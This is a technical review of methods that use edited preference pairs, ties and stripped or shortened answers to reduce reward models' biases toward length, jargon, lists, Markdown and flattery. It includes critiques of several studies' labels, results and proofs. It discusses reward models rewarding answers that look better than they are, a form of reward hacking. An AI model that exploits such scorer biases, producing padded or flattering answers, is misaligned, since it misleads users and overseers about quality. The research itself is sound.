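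| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models picked every style less often after training. Their rate for jargon fell almost exactly to the human rate (21.7% against 20.9%), and their rate for length fell about halfway there. For structure, the models had started at the human rate and ended about 10 points below it, which raised miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%. For sycophancy, they had started below the human rate, and miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection.

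The intervals are wide because each estimate rests on fewer than 100 pairs. Only the reductions in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness are clearly different from zero, and neither of the increases is. The evidence that the pairs did harm on lists therefore depends mainly on the drop in skew, whose interval barely includes zero, and on people having liked the lists as much as the models did. The researchers treated the scores before and after training as separate samples, although both come from the same test pairs. A paired analysis might have given narrower intervals.

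A drop in miscalibration does not show that a model has learned when a style is appropriate. Let *s* be the model's skew and *h* the human skew. If the model picked styled versions at the right overall rate but with no regard to which ones people liked, its expected miscalibration would be

$$s(1-h) + h(1-s) = h + s(1-2h)$$

For jargon, *h* is 0.209. Lowering *s* from 0.475 to 0.217 at random would reduce miscalibration by 15 points, and the observed reduction was 17. For length, the same calculation gives a reduction of 5 points, and the observed reduction was 3.4. Nearly all of the improvement on these two styles could come from picking the styled version less often, regardless of which answer is better. The models may have learned more than that, but the study has too few test pairs to show it.

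In the formula, $1-2h$ is positive when people prefer the styled version less than half the time, so a lower skew reduces disagreement. When they prefer it more than half the time, as with lists, a lower skew increases disagreement unless the model becomes much better at choosing which lists to reject.

The researchers then pooled 500 pairs for each of the three styles on which the pairs had helped: length, jargon and vagueness. The resulting models picked the longer version 45.2% of the time, the jargon version just over 23% and the vague version 38.5%. The length result is almost the same as with 1,000 length pairs alone. Either most of the effect comes from the first 500 pairs, or the jargon and vagueness pairs also reduced the preference for length, perhaps because those rewrites tend to be longer. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 points on average.

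### Why the list pairs overcorrected

In the 750 made-to-order pairs, the selection rule leaves lists out of every chosen answer and the rewrite puts one in every rejected answer. A reward model can therefore fit these pairs perfectly by penalising lists, without using the content. The 250 Chatbot Arena pairs counteract this, but too weakly. Even if the structured answer had won all 250, it would have won only a quarter of the 1,000 training pairs, whereas it won about 90% when people judged lists directly.

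Many of the labels were probably also wrong by human standards. Suppose 75% of people prefer the chosen answer when both are plain, and 90% prefer a list when the content is equal. If the two effects add up as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, adding a list to the rejected answer leaves only 25% preferring the chosen answer, but the training label still favours it. Keeping the original label is safe unless people like the style and the two answers are close in quality.

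In the scoring formula used earlier, the pairs lowered *b*, the weight on the style, below the value that matches human preference. The damage was modest, probably because the models had little training on these pairs. They still picked structured versions about 80% of the time, so they had not learned that a list is always bad. More pairs of the same kind, or more passes over them, would probably weaken this preference further.

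### Correcting only the excess

The study supports measuring how often people and the reward model each prefer the styled version when the content is the same, then making training pairs only for styles that the reward model prefers more often than people do. Of the five styles, this rule selects length, jargon and vagueness, with gaps of about 26 points for length and 27 for jargon, and excludes structure and sycophancy. If the researchers had trained only on the three selected styles and left the other two unchanged, the mean miscalibration would have been about 30.8% instead of 32.5%.

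About 750 rewritten pairs brought the skew toward jargon to the human rate, while 1,000 left the skew toward length 11 points above the human rate for length. There is no standard number of pairs, so a developer following the rule has to re-measure the skew during training and stop when it reaches the human rate. As a further precaution, a developer can add the style to some chosen answers, or to both answers in a pair, so that it no longer marks the rejected answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

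The right rate also differs between prompts, as with the requested tables discussed earlier. When GPT-4o labels lists, it is instructed to judge whether the question calls for one, so a developer could use its judgements to exclude those questions from the training pairs.

Sycophancy is the hardest case for the rule. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a reward model that matches them will too. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves warn that flattering models reinforce users' biases. A developer might reasonably want a model that rewards flattery less than people do, and would then accept the higher miscalibration that results. The developer would still need the measurement to know how far the model departs from human preference.

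### Comparing the pairs with ordinary preference data

Some of the improvement might have come from training on additional preference data of any kind. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same type of pair in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to describe what a reward model rewards. From its descriptions of 50 answer pairs, they extracted six suspicious habits, including padding, more formal wording, restating the user's context and using "should" where "can" would do. GPT-4o added these habits to rejected answers in the Skywork data. A filter then kept only the pairs in which the chosen answer was still substantively better, which addresses the problem of wrong labels described above.

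The control model was trained on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models overrate answers that look better than they are.

| Reward model | Overall, before training | Overall, ordinary pairs | Overall, targeted pairs | Style category, before | Style category, ordinary pairs | Style category, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
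| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

Ordinary pairs account for 60% to 71% of the overall gain. In the style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three reward models. Their largest advantage over ordinary pairs was in the sycophancy category, at 6.2 points on both FsfairX and RM-Mistral and 1.0 on Skywork, partly because the ordinary pairs had lowered all three models' scores there. In the broken-reasoning category, the targeted pairs beat ordinary ones by 4.3 points on FsfairX and 5.0 on RM-Mistral and made no difference on Skywork. This hints that filtered pairs can improve a model's judgement of substance, though the differences are small and have no confidence intervals. On JudgeBench, a general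 test, the targeted pairs raised one model's score slightly and lowered the other two.

The filter doesn't replace measuring what people want. He and colleagues used language models to decide which habits were biases and to validate the rewritten pairs. One of the six habits is adding precise uncertainty ranges or caveats, which a reader of a medical or financial answer may value highly. Pairs that put such caveats only in rejected answers could teach a reward model to penalize honest expressions of doubt.

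Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models only with the originals, without a control of this kind. This probably matters little for jargon, because ordinary Skywork pairs slightly favour it, and training on more of them would be unlikely to cut the jargon skew by 26 points. The smaller change on length could come more from further training in general, which this comparison cannot separate from the effect of the counterfactual pairs.

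## Pairs that shorten or strip an answer while keeping its content

Bharadwaj and colleagues added styles only to rejected answers. A developer can also shorten the chosen answer or remove its headings, bold type and bullets, without changing the label. The model then has to score the better answer higher even though it lacks the style that reward models score too highly. Such pairs are meant to stop a model from fitting its training data by penalising a style, as it could with the list pairs.

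A reward model can still learn to penalise formatting after a developer strips it from the preferred answer. If the rejected answer is still formatted, the new pair fits that penalty too. Training on both the new pair and the original guards against this. The preferred answer was formatted in the original pair, so it wins both with and without formatting, and a model that penalises formatting does worse on the original.

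### Four answers to one prompt

The earlier question was whether water boils at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain top. The correct plain answer is "Lower, because the air pressure is lower." A wrong plain answer is "Higher, because the air is thinner." Each also has a formatted version, with a heading, the key word in bold and the reason in a bulleted list. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives four pairs, and the correct answer should score higher in all of them. The last column uses the earlier scoring formula, in which *a* is the model's sensitivity to correctness and *b* is its preference for formatting.

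| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | How the developer gets the pair | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, formatted | wrong, plain | keeps the original | *a* + *b* |
| correct, formatted | wrong, formatted | adds formatting to the wrong answer | *a* |
| correct, plain | wrong, plain | strips the correct answer | *a* |
| correct, plain | wrong, formatted | makes both edits | *a* − *b* |

Formatting appears on two winners and two losers, so it no longer predicts the label. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is ln(1 + e^(−gap)). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, each of the four pairs has a loss of 0.31, for a total of 1.25. If the model penalises formatting with *b* = −1, the loss on the last pair falls to 0.13, but the loss on the first rises to 0.69 and the total rises to 1.45. Rewarding formatting with *b* = 1 gives the same total. If the model were trained on the last pair alone, it could keep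 lowering its loss by increasing the penalty.

A model that cannot tell right from wrong (*a* = 0) also has its lowest total loss on the four pairs, 2.77, when it ignores formatting. It can reduce that loss only by detecting the error. This result requires equal numbers of the first and last kinds of pair. Ordinary preference data usually contain a surplus of the first kind, so a developer has to count those pairs before deciding how many of the others to add. If people like the formatting for its own sake, some of that surplus should stay.

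RM-Bench extends this grid to three styles. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark starts from formatted answers, so its plain correct answers are stripped versions of those. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a human-labelled preference dataset and reports results for individual cells of the grid. Its English reward model picked a concise correct answer over a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. The figure fell to 59.8% against a long wrong answer and to 54.9% against a long wrong answer with Markdown. For this model, length accounted for most of the drop and Markdown for about five points. Shortened answers would therefore be a more useful addition to its training data than stripped ones, although some of the gap may come from content that the concise versions leave out.

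### Content-fixed and length-fixed edits

Kim and colleagues, whose causal graph separates content from length, tried shortening answers on a large scale. Their content-fixed edits change an answer's length but keep its meaning, and their length-fixed edits do the reverse. Two answers count as equal in length if they fall into the same one of the five bins described earlier. The bins are coarse enough that answers of 210 and 370 tokens count as equal, since the fourth bin runs from 204 to 377.

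GPT-4o-mini made the edits. One example starts from a short answer about a singer's albums. The edits that keep the content fixed pad the answer with filler, repeat its points, condense it or turn it into a bulleted list. The edits that keep the length fixed replace facts (the fourth album becomes the fifth, the 1970s become the 1980s), leave out the album titles, add the names of hit songs, or swap figurative and literal wording.

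Kim and colleagues used the content-fixed edits to find out which preferences depend on length. Suppose answer A has 300 tokens and answer B has 120, and a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.5. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to B's length, giving A′, and lengthens B to A's length, giving B′. If A′ scores 1.2, it loses to B, and the model's preference has flipped although the content is supposed to be the same. If B′ scores 1.8, it still loses to A, and there is no flip. The flip ratio is the share of such comparisons in which the preference reverses:

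$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of flipped preferences}}{\text{number of comparisons with an edited answer}}$$

Kim and colleagues flag a pair as length-biased if F is above 0.5. They chose this threshold because the ratios cluster near 0 and near 1, with few pairs in between.

Kim and colleagues also define length bias by a set of rules, under which a preference is biased if the winning answer is longer and its content is no better. Applying the rules requires knowing which answer has better content, and no one had assessed that for tens of thousands of pairs, so the flip test serves as a substitute. Flips are easy to count, but they have two possible causes. A′ may lose because the model had been rewarding length, or because the shortening removed something useful. The study includes pairs up to three bins apart, so some edits had to compress an answer of at least 377 tokens to 98 or fewer,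 about a quarter of its length or less, without losing any content.

The numbers at each stage were as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs in the source collection | 699,000 |
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer by one to three bins | 225,358 |
| Random sample taken for editing | 50,000 |
| Edited pairs (474,000 content-fixed, 471,000 length-fixed) | about 945,000 |
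| Source pairs that went through the flip test | 49,861 |
| Source pairs flagged as length-biased | 23,651 (47.4%) |
| Training pairs from content-fixed edits that caused a flip | 198,778 |
| Training pairs from length-fixed edits | 213,699 |
| Training pairs after removing duplicates | 412,286 |

A classifier meant to catch edits that had changed the wrong property removed fewer than 1% of them. The 47.4% share of flagged pairs applies only to this sample, in which the preferred answer is always longer. The final training set is also less varied than its size suggests, because it comes from 23,651 source pairs with about 17 variants each.

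### Labels taken from the model's own flips

In the pair type described at the start, a developer strips the better answer and keeps the label, so the reward model has to learn that the stripped answer still wins. Kim and colleagues labelled their pairs differently. If shortening A made the model switch to B, they took the switch as evidence that A had won only through its length, and they labelled B as chosen and the shortened A′ as rejected. Where people had preferred A, the new label contradicts the human one.

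That is correct whenever the annotators were themselves swayed by length. A rough calculation suggests that this happens much less often than the flip test implies. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, so that the longer answer is really the better one half the time, and suppose annotators err only by favouring length. If the longer answer wins a fraction *q* of comparisons, the share of those wins that are mistakes is

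$$\frac{q - 0.5}{q} = 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, *q* ranged from 55.7% to 63.1%, which gives a mistake rate of between 10% and 21% for such labels. For that rate to reach 47.4%, the longer answer would have to win 95% of comparisons. The preference for longer answers may be stronger in Kim and colleagues' sample, where the lengths always differ by at least one bin, but if longer answers are also somewhat better on average, fewer of the labels are wrong. Many of the reversed labels are probably errors.

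The flips are also doubtful because neither version of the model that Kim and colleagues may have used is a good source of judgments about content. They removed the human labels and scored every pair with OpenLLaMA-3B, which they call a reference reward model. OpenLLaMA-3B is the name of a base language model, which has no preference training and no layer that outputs a score. If they used it as it was, the scoring layer would have started from random values and its flips would mean little. If they meant the preference-trained version, the labels come from a reward model that scores 48.6% on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%.

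The length-fixed pairs have a separate labelling problem. Kim and colleagues treat every length-fixed edit as a degraded version of the original and train the model to prefer the original. That preference is right when the edit replaces a true claim with a false one. It is doubtful when the edit adds the names of hit songs, which makes the answer more specific, and arbitrary when the edit turns a figure of speech into a plain statement. The classifier checked whether the meaning had changed, but a change of meaning can be an improvement.

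### Accuracy near chance after training

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on the 412,286 pairs with a margin loss, which is zero when the chosen answer scores at least 0.5 points higher than the rejected one and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. One model started from the OpenLLaMA-3B base model. The other two started from an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. They updated every weight in one of these (full fine-tuning) and used LoRA for the other.

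Their most direct test of length bias uses votes from Chatbot Arena. They selected pairs in which the answers were at least two bins apart and people preferred the shorter one, then counted how often the reward model agreed with that preference. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, alongside the score for random guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Existing reward model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Trained from base model |
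|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, shorter answer preferred | 50 | 24.9 | 49.3 | 24.8 | 50.8 |
| RewardBench, mean | 50 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 50 | 71.8 | 49.1 | 73.2 | 46.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 50 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 50 | 33.4 | 52.9 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 50 | 42.0 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 25 | 36.4 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 41.6 |
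| RewardBench 2, Math | 25 | 35.0 | 24.4 | 33.6 | 31.1 |

The existing reward model chose the longer answer in about three quarters of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and full fine-tuning reduced that to half. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness and describe the results across RewardBench categories as more balanced. The results are balanced because the model scores about 50% in every category. A reward model that ignored length and judged content would score above 50% on the Chatbot Arena pairs, since people preferred one answer in each. The fine-tuned model no longer relies on length, but it has almost no other basis for choosing the better answer.

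Removing the length cue lowered accuracy on Chat from 71.8% to 49.1%, which suggests that the original model had been getting these items right largely because the better answers were longer. Accuracy on Safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. Many Safety items have a refusal as the better answer, and refusals tend to be short, so a preference for length would have pushed the original model towards the wrong choice. The mean rose only slightly because the two effects offset each other.

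The best evidence of a gain in substance is the Factuality score on RewardBench 2, which rose by almost ten points to 46.1%. Guessing scores 25%, and the three runs ranged only from 45.1% to 47.0%. Pairs with substituted facts could plausibly have this effect. But accuracy on Math fell to the level of guessing, and precise instruction following fell from 27.5% to 19.7%. Kim and colleagues report that the mean over RewardBench 2 rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the five category scores they list for the original model average 29.3%, so the mean appears to have fallen slightly.

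The starting model limits what the experiment can show. It is small and was already at chance on RewardBench overall, when larger open reward models scored above 90%. In the earlier scoring formula it had a large *b* and an *a* close to zero, and setting *b* to zero leaves such a model with almost no basis for ranking answers. The same pairs might help a reward model more if it can already detect errors when styles match. ODIN, a rival method with separate outputs for quality and length that Kim and colleagues rebuilt on the same base model, scored similarly, with 46.3% on the Chatbot Arena pairs and 49.6% on RewardBench.

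Kim and colleagues also trained language models on these rewards and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 36–37% with the two debiased ones. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 28.5% to 31–33%, and the answers became almost half as long.

### Why LoRA left the bias in place

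The LoRA model scored 24.8% on the Chatbot Arena pairs, nearly the same as the model it started from, and its RewardBench scores changed by less than two points in every category. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LoRA because the output layer that produces the score stayed frozen, but the design of the pairs suggests another explanation.

Every training pair in this study has two answers of about the same length. The content-fixed edits bring one answer to the length of the other, and the length-fixed edits preserve length by definition. If a model's score is *a* times content plus *b* times length, the length terms cancel in every pair, so the loss does not depend on *b*. Under this simple model, the pairs neither encourage a length preference nor penalise an existing one, contrary to Kim and colleagues' argument that repeated training on equal-length pairs gradually weakens a model's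 response to length.

This fits all three results. The model trained from the base model started with no length preference and did not learn one. The LoRA model kept the preference it started with. The fully fine-tuned model lost its preference, perhaps because training all its weights for three passes over 412,286 pairs overwrote much of what it had learned before, including whatever had given it 71.8% on Chat.

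Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned with LoRA, on only 1,000 pairs, and reduced their models' preference for longer answers by 15 points. The longer answer was the rejected one in their pairs, so the loss did depend on *b*. The two studies' models and training settings differ too much for a clean comparison, but there is little reason to conclude that LoRA cannot remove a style bias. A developer who wants to remove an existing length preference should include pairs in which a shortened better answer beats a longer worse one. Pairs matched on length are better suited to teaching the model about content. Kim and colleagues did not run both fine-tuning methods on the same mixture of pairs, which would show how much the method matters.

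### Stripping Markdown

Removing Markdown is easier than shortening an answer, which always requires choosing what to leave out. Except in tables and code, a short program can delete heading marks, asterisks and bullet symbols without changing any words.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on verified correct answers stripped of their Markdown. The closest is *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which strips the chosen answers in HelpSteer3, the human-labelled dataset mentioned above. Its fixed rules remove Markdown, repeated sentences, filler and template phrases, and shorten the chosen answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. The rules for mathematics and code are more cautious and must preserve all numbers.

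The paper's main method uses the stripped answers only to decide how much weight each training pair gets. At each training step, it measures how much the score gap changes when the stripped answer replaces the original, and whether the preference flips. The more a pair depends on presentation, the less weight it gets, down to a tenth of the normal weight. For a reward model built from Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose from 41.3% to 50.0% and accuracy on Easy stayed at about 91%.

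Liu and colleagues then added the stripped pairs to the training data, with the stripped chosen answer still labelled as the winner. The table shows overall accuracy on three benchmarks, where "weight" is the weight on the loss for the stripped pairs.

| Training of the Qwen3-4B reward model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
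| Reweighting only | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Reweighting, stripped pairs at weight 0.1 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 65.7 |
| Reweighting, stripped pairs at weight 0.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 65.1 |

Training on the stripped pairs made results slightly worse on all three benchmarks, and more so at the higher weight. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, although the differences are small and have no error estimates. The comparison does not show whether stripped pairs help a model trained without the reweighting, which already reduces the same bias. It also covers only overall accuracy, so a gain on the Hard split could be masked by a loss elsewhere.

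The labels are a likely reason for the loss. HelpSteer3's annotators compared answers with the formatting in place, and some of the answers they preferred would not be preferred without it. This is the reverse of the labelling problem with the list pairs, and a developer could reduce it by stripping only answers that annotators preferred by a wide margin.

Verified answers would avoid the problem, because a correct solution is still correct without its headings. *One Bias After Another* shows how a developer could collect them. Its researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions with known answers, 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had the same model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. They used these sets to test reward models, not to train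 them, but a developer could train on pairs that match the wrong solution with either the short or the long correct one. Training data for the recent reward models that penalise verbosity should include the pair with the long correct solution. The developer could complete the length comparisons by padding the wrong solution and pairing it with the short correct one, and could make the equivalent pairs for formatting with a program that deletes Markdown.

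## Pairs that change the substance, and pairs labelled as ties

The pairs described so far all start from a named style, such as lists, length or Markdown. A reward model can also give higher scores for features nobody has thought to check, such as a stock opening phrase. RRM and Crome, two Google DeepMind methods whose causal graphs appear earlier, make pairs without naming a style. Both also use pairs labelled as ties, meaning that the reward model should score the two answers equally.

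### Answers borrowed from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues make new pairs by matching each training example at random with two others. This gives each prompt six candidate answers, its own chosen and rejected answers and four from other prompts. They use three rules to label any pair from the six.

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it was the rejected answer in the original data.
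- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Each example has six answers, which form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, an on-topic answer beats a borrowed one, and the other six are ties. For the question about boiling water on a mountain top, "Lower, because the air pressure is lower" beats "Canberra", and so does the wrong answer "Higher, because the air is thinner". "Canberra" and a bulleted paragraph about Sydney, both borrowed, are labelled as a tie.

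The borrowed answer comes from the same pool as the prompt's own answers, so it is the longer or more formatted of the two about half the time. In the eight pairs with a winner, length and formatting therefore do not predict the label. These pairs teach relevance, which is easy to detect, and once the reward model has learned relevance, they lose their influence on style. If the model scores on-topic answers six points above off-topic ones, the size of the loss gradient on the gap is about 0.002, too small to remove a one-point bonus for formatting. Ties keep their influence because neither answer is on topic, so any score gap must come from something else, and the loss keeps pushing that gap towards zero.

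Liu and colleagues prove that if a reward model trains on both the original and added pairs, the causal graph has no arrow from the artifact (style and other features that do not depend on the prompt) to the preference label. The proof relies on the three rules, which do not mention style. It barely addresses the original pairs, which stay in the training data with any bias towards style they already had.

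The rule that an on-topic answer always wins relies on the assumption that even a rejected answer is acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. That assumption fails for dangerous requests. If a user asks how to plan a kidnapping and the rejected answer gives instructions, the rule ranks those instructions above a polite refusal borrowed from another prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested RRM on a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs which answer is better, without scoring each one separately. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. This overall change includes the gain on harder chat items and the loss on reasoning described earlier. They also trained a language model with each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model and 52.49%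 with RRM.

### The loss for a tie

For a tie, a developer needs a loss that is lowest when the two scores are equal. Crome's version averages two Bradley-Terry losses, one with the first answer as the winner and one with the second. If Δ is the score difference and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss is

$$T(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

When Δ is 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When Δ is 2, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, their logarithms are −0.127 and −2.127, and the loss is 1.13.

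| Score difference | Tie loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.48 |

The gradient on a tied pair is σ(Δ) − 0.5, so its magnitude never exceeds 0.5, whereas a badly misranked preference pair has a gradient with magnitude close to 1. The loss on a tied pair never falls below 0.69, so a dataset full of ties will have a high average training loss even if the model is perfect.

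In the earlier scoring formula, *b* is the weight on formatting. A tie between a formatted and a plain version of the same answer has a score gap of *b*, and the loss is lowest at *b* = 0. Adding more ties brings *b* closer to zero but cannot make it negative, which is an advantage over pairs that always put the style in the losing answer. The model can still give the style less credit than people do. If annotators choose the formatted version 55% of the time, a developer can replace the two weights of 0.5 in the tie loss with 0.55 and 0.45, which moves the minimum to a gap of 0.20.

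### Crome's edits along quality attributes

Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the new pairs.

1. Gemini reads a prompt and its two answers and names five attributes that matter for answering it, with weights that add up to 1.
2. For each attribute, it lists five specific elements that raise or lower it, such as leaving out a causal link.
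3. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, and the chosen answer to worsen one attribute, while trying to leave everything else alone. Five attributes and two answers give ten edited answers for each original pair.
4. Each improved answer beats the rejected answer it came from, and each chosen answer beats its worsened versions.
5. Two answers to the same prompt, original or edited, are set against an unrelated prompt and labelled as a tie.

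After checking and selection, the training set has about 3.5 times as many pairs as the original data.

One tie pairs two similar answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, with a replacement prompt that asks how two standards for serial cables differ. Both answers are useless for the new prompt, so the differences between them should not affect the score.

In the global-warming example, the prompt asks for a table of two causes. The edit that lowers accuracy replaces the claim that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they brighten the sky. The edit that lowers completeness leaves the table's description column empty. The edit that lowers conciseness adds a chatty opening and repeats several points.

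That last edit is effectively a style pair. Gemini chose format and conciseness as two of the five attributes for this prompt without being given a list of styles. For a factual question about network protocols, both Gemini and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 listed conciseness. So Crome probably reduces length bias partly by penalising padding directly, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues do with their padded rejected answers.

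### The combined loss

Crome adds the two kinds of loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preference pairs}} \ln \sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} T(\Delta)$$

In the first sum, which covers both the original and the edited pairs, Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. In the second, Δ is the difference between the tied answers' scores. The weight λ is 1 in all the experiments.

Both the June 2025 preprint and the ICLR 2026 version print a minus sign before the second sum, which would let a model lower its loss without limit by pushing the scores of tied answers further apart. The text describes the term as bringing their difference close to zero, so the minus is almost certainly a misprint, and anyone reimplementing the method should use a plus.

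The earlier worked example, which had 100 aligned pairs (correct answer formatted) and 100 opposed pairs (correct answer plain), shows why a developer might want both ties and substance pairs. The table shows the effect of adding 500 ties between two versions of the same answer, 500 substance pairs in which a correct answer beats a wrong one in the same style, or both.

| Pairs added | *a* | *b* | Correct answer wins when styles match | Plain correct answer beats formatted wrong one |
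|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 1.30 | 71% | 40% |
| 500 ties | 0.63 | 0.30 | 65% | 58% |
| 500 substance pairs | 3.20 | 3.20 | 96% | 50% |
| 500 of each | 2.21 | 0.35 | 90% | 87% |

Ties alone nearly remove the preference for formatting, but they also make the model less sensitive to correctness. The original data still contain 60 opposed pairs in which annotators chose the wrong answer. With *b* held near zero, the model can fit those labels only by lowering *a*.

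Substance pairs alone have the opposite problem. They raise *a*, which makes the same 60 labels harder to fit, and *b* rises to compensate. The model becomes very good at comparing answers in the same style, but it still picks a formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one half the time. A benchmark in which style rarely conflicts with correctness would show a large improvement but would not reveal this failure.

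### A theorem for ideal edits

The preprint uses a theorem to explain why editing substance alone might be enough. The theorem assumes an answer has *k* substance attributes and *ℓ* style attributes, each either present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of a few substance attributes and products of pairs of them, while the learned reward may also use the style attributes. Each edit flips one substance attribute and changes nothing else. No style attribute is a consequence of a substance attribute.

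Given *m* such edits and the exact change in true reward for each, a regression that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data recovers the true weights with an error of roughly

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{rest}}\rVert_1 \left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where θ_rest contains the true weights outside the largest few. The number of styles enters only through a logarithm. With five substance attributes, going from 10 possible styles to 1,000 requires only about 2.6 times as many edits for the same second term, which is why the method does not need a list of styles.

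An ideal edit leaves the style attributes the same in both answers, so their contributions cancel in the score difference, as the length terms did in the length-matched pairs of Kim and colleagues. In the theorem, the style weights are zero because the regression favors small weights and uses only edited pairs. A real reward model also trains on the original pairs, where style helps predict the label, and the edited pairs don't counteract the weight it learns to put on style.

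The proof's guarantee of exact recovery also requires fewer than *k*/80 non-zero weights, so *k* must exceed 80 for the guarantee to cover even one, but Crome names five attributes per prompt. The ICLR version keeps only a short remark about the size of the error and lists formal guarantees of invariance to style as future work.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because edits to substance also change some aspects of style, such as length. If most improvements to clarity and completeness add words, the longer answer wins most of those pairs, and training on them strengthens the reward model's length bias. This is why they also place the edited pairs under unrelated prompts and label them as ties.

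The ties correct this only if the reward model favours length regardless of the prompt. A model can also minimise the loss on the ties by giving both answers the same low score for being off topic, while keeping its full preference for length among on-topic answers.

### RewardBench results

Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback, each in pairwise and Bradley-Terry versions, starting from three language models of different sizes. The left half of the table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in percent, and the right half gives Crome's lead over RRM in percentage points.

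| Starting model | Type | Plain | RRM | Crome | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
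| Gemma-2-2B | pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Crome has the highest average in all six comparisons and leads RRM on safety and reasoning in each. RRM does better than Crome on Chat in five, but by small margins, since every model scores above 92% there. On Chat-Hard, which contains the more difficult chat items, RRM leads in three of the six.

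The average gives the four categories equal weight, so the 12.4-point lead on safety accounts for 3.1 of the 5.3 points by which the pairwise Gemma-2-9B version of Crome beats RRM. The Gemma-2-9B figures are means of three training runs, and the four-category averages for RRM and Crome varied by less than 0.3 points between runs. The other four rows come from single runs, so a lead of a point or two in one category means little.

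In a best-of-N test, Gemma-2-9B wrote 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt, and Crome and RRM each selected one. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45.5% of the time and RRM's 22.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. With four answers per prompt, the figures were 28.0% and 14.1%, so the selections differed more often when there were more answers to choose from, but Crome's advantage stayed at about two to one.

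### Three ways to make a tie

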